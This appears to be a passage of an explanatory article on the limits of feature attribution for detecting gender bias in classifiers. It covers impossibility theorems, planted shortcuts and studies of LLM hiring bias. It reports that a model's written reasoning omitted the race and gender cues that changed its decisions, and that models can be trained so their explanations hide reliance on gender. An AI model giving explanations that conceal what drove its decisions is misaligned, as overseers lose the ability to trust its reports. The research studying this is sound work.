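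Bias can come through inputs other than gender. Mehrabi and colleagues built artificial data in which 90% of one gender and 10% of the other have a certain feature, which could be a qualification. The correct label is positive for 70% of people with the feature and 30% of those without it. A classifier that uses only the feature accepts 90% of one gender and 10% of the other. Gender gets an attribution of exactly zero, yet the acceptance rates differ by 80 percentage points. In their experiment, switching off gender made little difference to fairness or accuracy, while switching off the other feature greatly reduced both the bias and the accuracy. If the feature is a real qualification, some people would call the classifier fair despite the gap.

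*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when equally good models can rank two features differently, no ranking can at once match each model, stay the same across models and put every pair of features in order. The proof is a further reason to distrust a low score for "her" from a single run, because "she" and "her" are redundant and equally good models may rank them differently.

A word's attribution can be zero even when the model's output depends on that word. The next table shows four invented models, each with a single input whose value is 0 at the baseline and 1 in the actual text. Because there is only one input, completeness makes its attribution equal to the model's output on the text minus its output on the baseline.

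| Output as the input goes from 0.9 to 1.1 | Output on the text | Output on the baseline | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Rises from 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Stays at 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Rises from 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

An attribution can be zero or 0.5 whether or not the model responds to small changes in the text. This is because the attribution depends on the model's output at the baseline, which may be unrelated to how the model behaves near the text.

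### The theorem and its limits

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) turns this observation into a theorem about IG, SHAP and every other method that is both complete and linear. A method is linear in this sense if, when a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

The theorem considers someone who wants to decide between two descriptions of a model, such as "the output changes when this input changes slightly" and "it doesn't", using only the attributions. Sensitivity is the chance of correctly recognising a model that responds, and specificity is the chance of correctly recognising one that doesn't, each taken for the model on which the test does worst. For any such test,

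$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Flipping a coin already reaches this limit, with 50% for both. A test that always recognised responsive models could not be guaranteed to recognise any unresponsive ones.

The result requires two conditions:

- **The baseline lies outside the range of changes in question.** In the table, the range is 0.9 to 1.1 and the baseline is 0.
- **The set of possible models is rich enough.** It must include models that behave in either way near the text and follow simple bent lines elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size can do this.

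The proof uses the same idea as the table. For any behaviour near the text and any attribution, some model has both, because its output can vary between the text and the baseline in whatever way produces the required total.

This result describes the worst case among all possible models, so IG could still do better than guessing on some trained classifiers. If the model is known to be linear, attributions recover its behaviour exactly. Training on real data might also rule out the worst-case models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. IG and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments, both at predicting whether increasing an input would raise the output and at finding the inputs that the output was sensitive to. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular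 data, but no method did well on the images.

The paper that proves the theorem includes no tests on text. The theorem also doesn't directly cover replacing a word with a mask token when that token is the baseline, because the baseline has to lie outside the range of changes. So it doesn't contradict the evidence that IG scores on BERT correlate with the effect of swapping identity words. It does mean that completeness can't guarantee such a correlation, so the evidence for one has to come from experiments.

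Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, reach a more general conclusion for tabular data. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, but informative if its slopes and curvature are known to be small. SHAP is uninformative for unrestricted decision trees but informative for shallow ones.

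A follow-up idea is to report how stable an explanation is. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that SHAP values become informative when they are reported with a region in which they barely change. The same argument works for IG with a fixed baseline. If the baseline output is zero, a text's attributions add up to 0.8, and their changes within a region total at most 0.1, then the output in that region stays between 0.7 and 0.9. But someone must first show that the attributions are stable, and it may be easier to compare the outputs directly.

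Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend comparing outputs. They show that running a model on randomly altered inputs can reliably detect sensitivity if the model's slopes are limited. By their formula, if the slope never exceeds 1, five runs have a 92% chance of detecting that a 5% change in one input can shift the output by more than 1%. For ten inputs changed together, they estimate that roughly 20,000 runs are needed.

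### Signals nobody suspected

People often use attribution in the hope that it will reveal a problem nobody thought to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this on images in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and for some networks they planted a shortcut, such as a hospital tag that appeared only on images of one class. They confirmed that these networks relied on the shortcut by adding it to other images. This switched the prediction to the shortcut's class more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 10% for the normal networks.

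They then measured how closely the attributions resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Two random images would score close to 0, and identical ones 1. These are the results for IG on images with the tag:

| Network | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the tag | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Doesn't rely on the tag | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

Integrated Gradients highlighted the tag when the network used it, but often highlighted it almost as strongly when the network didn't. A blurred background was hard for every method to detect, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

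Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. On a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5, the median rating of a classifier with a planted shortcut was 4 without explanations and 3 with attributions from SmoothGrad. Warning people about possible shortcuts didn't lower the rating with SmoothGrad further. The median fell to 2, a clear rejection, only when people had been warned and also had a tool that tests for features chosen in advance.

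Some later work is more optimistic. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) studies classifiers that use both text and images. It measures how each prediction's attribution is split between the two, then compares that split with those in a reference group of normal cases. This method flagged every planted image shortcut and 73.8% of the planted text shortcuts, with no false alarms. A looser threshold caught 81.0% of the text shortcuts, with false alarms on 4.4% to 6.7% of normal inputs. These results are good, but the method needs normal cases for comparison, and it looks for shifts in attribution between text and images, which gendered words in a biography would not cause.

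Other researchers look for shortcuts inside the model instead. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) finds and names them from the model's weights, including in language tasks, and *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) searches the internal representations of image classifiers. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still calls finding such correlations a significant challenge for current methods.

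Gender in biographies falls between a known and an unknown signal, because the developer knows to look for gender but not which words indicate it. On real résumés, SHAP revealed "Eagle Scout", which hand-made lists had missed. Attributions can therefore find some of these words, but the evidence doesn't suggest that they find all of them.

### What people notice in an explanation

Even a correct attribution helps only if someone recognises what it means. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with the help of a deliberately biased model. The model predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the male applicants they saw and 40% of the female applicants. One version used the applicant's gender, and the other used the applicant's university, which was sometimes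 a women's college. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction.

The charts helped people notice the bias when gender appeared in them, but not when the model used women's colleges as a proxy. The model was linear, so the contributions were exact, and a poor attribution method can't explain the failure. In both versions, the charts also led people to accept fewer women, perhaps because an explanation makes a biased prediction easier to justify.

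Participants with charts recognised the unfairness of the proxy version more often and made fairer decisions when they also learned that the model was biased and which universities were associated with women. Someone reviewing a removal list should therefore see how strongly each word is associated with gender, as well as its attribution.

### High scores and the effect of removal

In a model that adds up the contributions of its words, removing a word with an attribution of 0.5 lowers the output by 0.5. When words interact, the output can change by a different amount, so a high attribution doesn't guarantee that removing the word will change the decision.

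Compare the earlier "nurse" score, min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂), with a score that requires both words:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$$

Here *x*₁ could stand for "air" and *x*₂ for "force", in a classifier that reacts only to the full phrase. Along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both inputs equal *α*, and the gradient for *x*₁ is *x*₂, which is also *α*. The attribution is therefore

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = (1 - 0)\int_0^1 \alpha\, d\alpha = 0.5$$

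and by symmetry the other word also gets 0.5. These are the same scores that "she" and "nursing" received, but deleting a word has a completely different effect:

| Score | Attribution of each word | Output with both words | Output after deleting one |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| *x*₁*x*₂ | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The attributions don't distinguish the three models. Deleting one word at a time does distinguish them, but it misses the redundancy in the top row. Testing every combination of words soon becomes impractical, since 20 words have more than a million combinations. Deleting the whole proposed list at once and seeing what changes is more useful.

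Removing a word may lower the classifier's score without changing its decision. If the classifier labels someone a nurse whenever the score exceeds 0.5, a fall from 0.95 to 0.60 doesn't change the label. Retraining without the word can also lead the classifier to rely on other words that carry the same information.

### Clean attributions after debiasing

Suppose the same attribution method gives "she" a high score before debiasing and a score near zero afterwards. If the developer deleted the word from the texts, its score had to disappear, and the change provides no information about the remaining words. If the developer kept the word and penalised its attribution, the penalty may have changed the explanation more than the classifier's decisions. Developers can even train a model so that its explanations understate how much it relies on gender.

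In experiments by Wang and colleagues, using attributions to pick the fairest version of a language model also worked worse than picking at random. Brandl and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa with five methods meant to improve fairness and three meant to produce better explanations, then measured both. Models whose highlighted words agreed better with people's choices were not reliably fairer, and the fairness methods did not always make models fairer either. For the biographies, the comparison with people rests on only 100 annotated texts, but the researchers also found that explanation quality and fairness were independent in cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

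Other measures of bias can also mislead. In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) tested three ways of debiasing language models before fine-tuning. One greatly reduced the measured association between the embeddings of stereotyped words and gendered words, but it strengthened the model's preference for one gender when filling the gap in sentences like "_ is a doctor". Another had the opposite effect on the two measures. A new classifier could still detect substantial gender information in the debiased embeddings. None of the methods, used alone, consistently reduced bias in the finished text classifiers.

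### Stronger evidence

Other tests can answer more specific questions about bias, though each has its own blind spot.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions | Which words deserve a closer look | Words that substitute for each other |
| Counterfactual pairs | That swapping certain words changes the output | Proxies that nobody swapped |
| Error rates by gender | That one group gets worse results | Which words are responsible |
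| New gender classifier | That gender is still recoverable | Whether the task classifier uses it |
| Edits to internal representations | That the edited information affects decisions | Gender information stored in other ways |

Error rates by gender show whether a classifier makes more mistakes about women or men, but estimating them requires gender labels and plenty of data. In *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023) trained 200 models on random samples of Bias in Bios. With samples of 10,000 biographies, the true positive rate (TPR) for surgeons was usually lower for women than for men, but sometimes higher. Such a sample contains 51 female surgeons, about 15 of them in the test set, so correctly classifying one more raises the women's TPR by nearly 7 percentage points.

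Gender gaps on different measures can also move in opposite directions. When Jourdan and colleagues gave all the biographies the same first name and the same gender markers, the models labelled more women as surgeons and physicians. They correctly labelled more of the women who were surgeons, which narrowed the TPR gap. But a smaller share of the women they labelled as surgeons were surgeons, which widened the gap in precision. For physicians, the TPR gap already favoured women, and neutralising the gender markers widened it.

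Counterfactual pairs are the most direct way to show that a feature of the input causes a model's output to change, but the result holds only for the conditions tested. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models real résumés with names that suggested a Black or White man or woman, and asked whether to interview the candidate. The prompts told the models not to discriminate, and in a simple version of the test they showed almost no bias. For Mistral Small 24B, adding a real company's name and location and a description of its culture raised the difference in interview rates between Black and White candidates from 2 to 11 percentage points, in favour of Black candidates.

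The bias also depended on details that seem unrelated to race or gender. With Meta's company description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when they could answer only yes or no. The difference disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning first, and returned when they were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Every significant bias favoured Black over White candidates or female over male candidates, although the gender effects were generally smaller. A developer who ran only the simple test would have concluded that the models were fair.

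The models' own explanations didn't reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Written reasoning is a different kind of explanation from an IG score, but it too can sound plausible and leave out what changed the decision.

They then edited the models' internal representations. For each layer, they calculated the average representation of texts about each group, such as men and women, and found the direction *u* that separates the two averages. During the hiring task, they replaced every representation *v* with

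$$v' = v - (\langle v, u\rangle - b)\,u$$

where ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is the position of *v* along that direction and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. Every candidate then has the same position along *u*. They did this for both race and gender, which reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1.

The edit also worked when a college stood in for race. Karvonen and Marks replaced the names with membership of an alumni network, from either a historically Black college or a mostly White one. The models favoured candidates linked to the Black colleges, and the edit greatly reduced this preference, even though the direction for race had been calculated from separate, artificial texts that never mentioned these colleges. This is much better evidence that the models were responding to race than a high attribution on "Morehouse College" would be,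 because that score could also reflect the college's location or academic reputation.

The method requires access to the model's internal numbers, so Karvonen and Marks could use it only on open models. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. If an edit has no effect, the model may still use gender information that lies along other directions or that no single direction captures. The tests covered only two racial groups and two genders, and mostly left out detailed job descriptions. Including these descriptions might change the results, as the company descriptions did.
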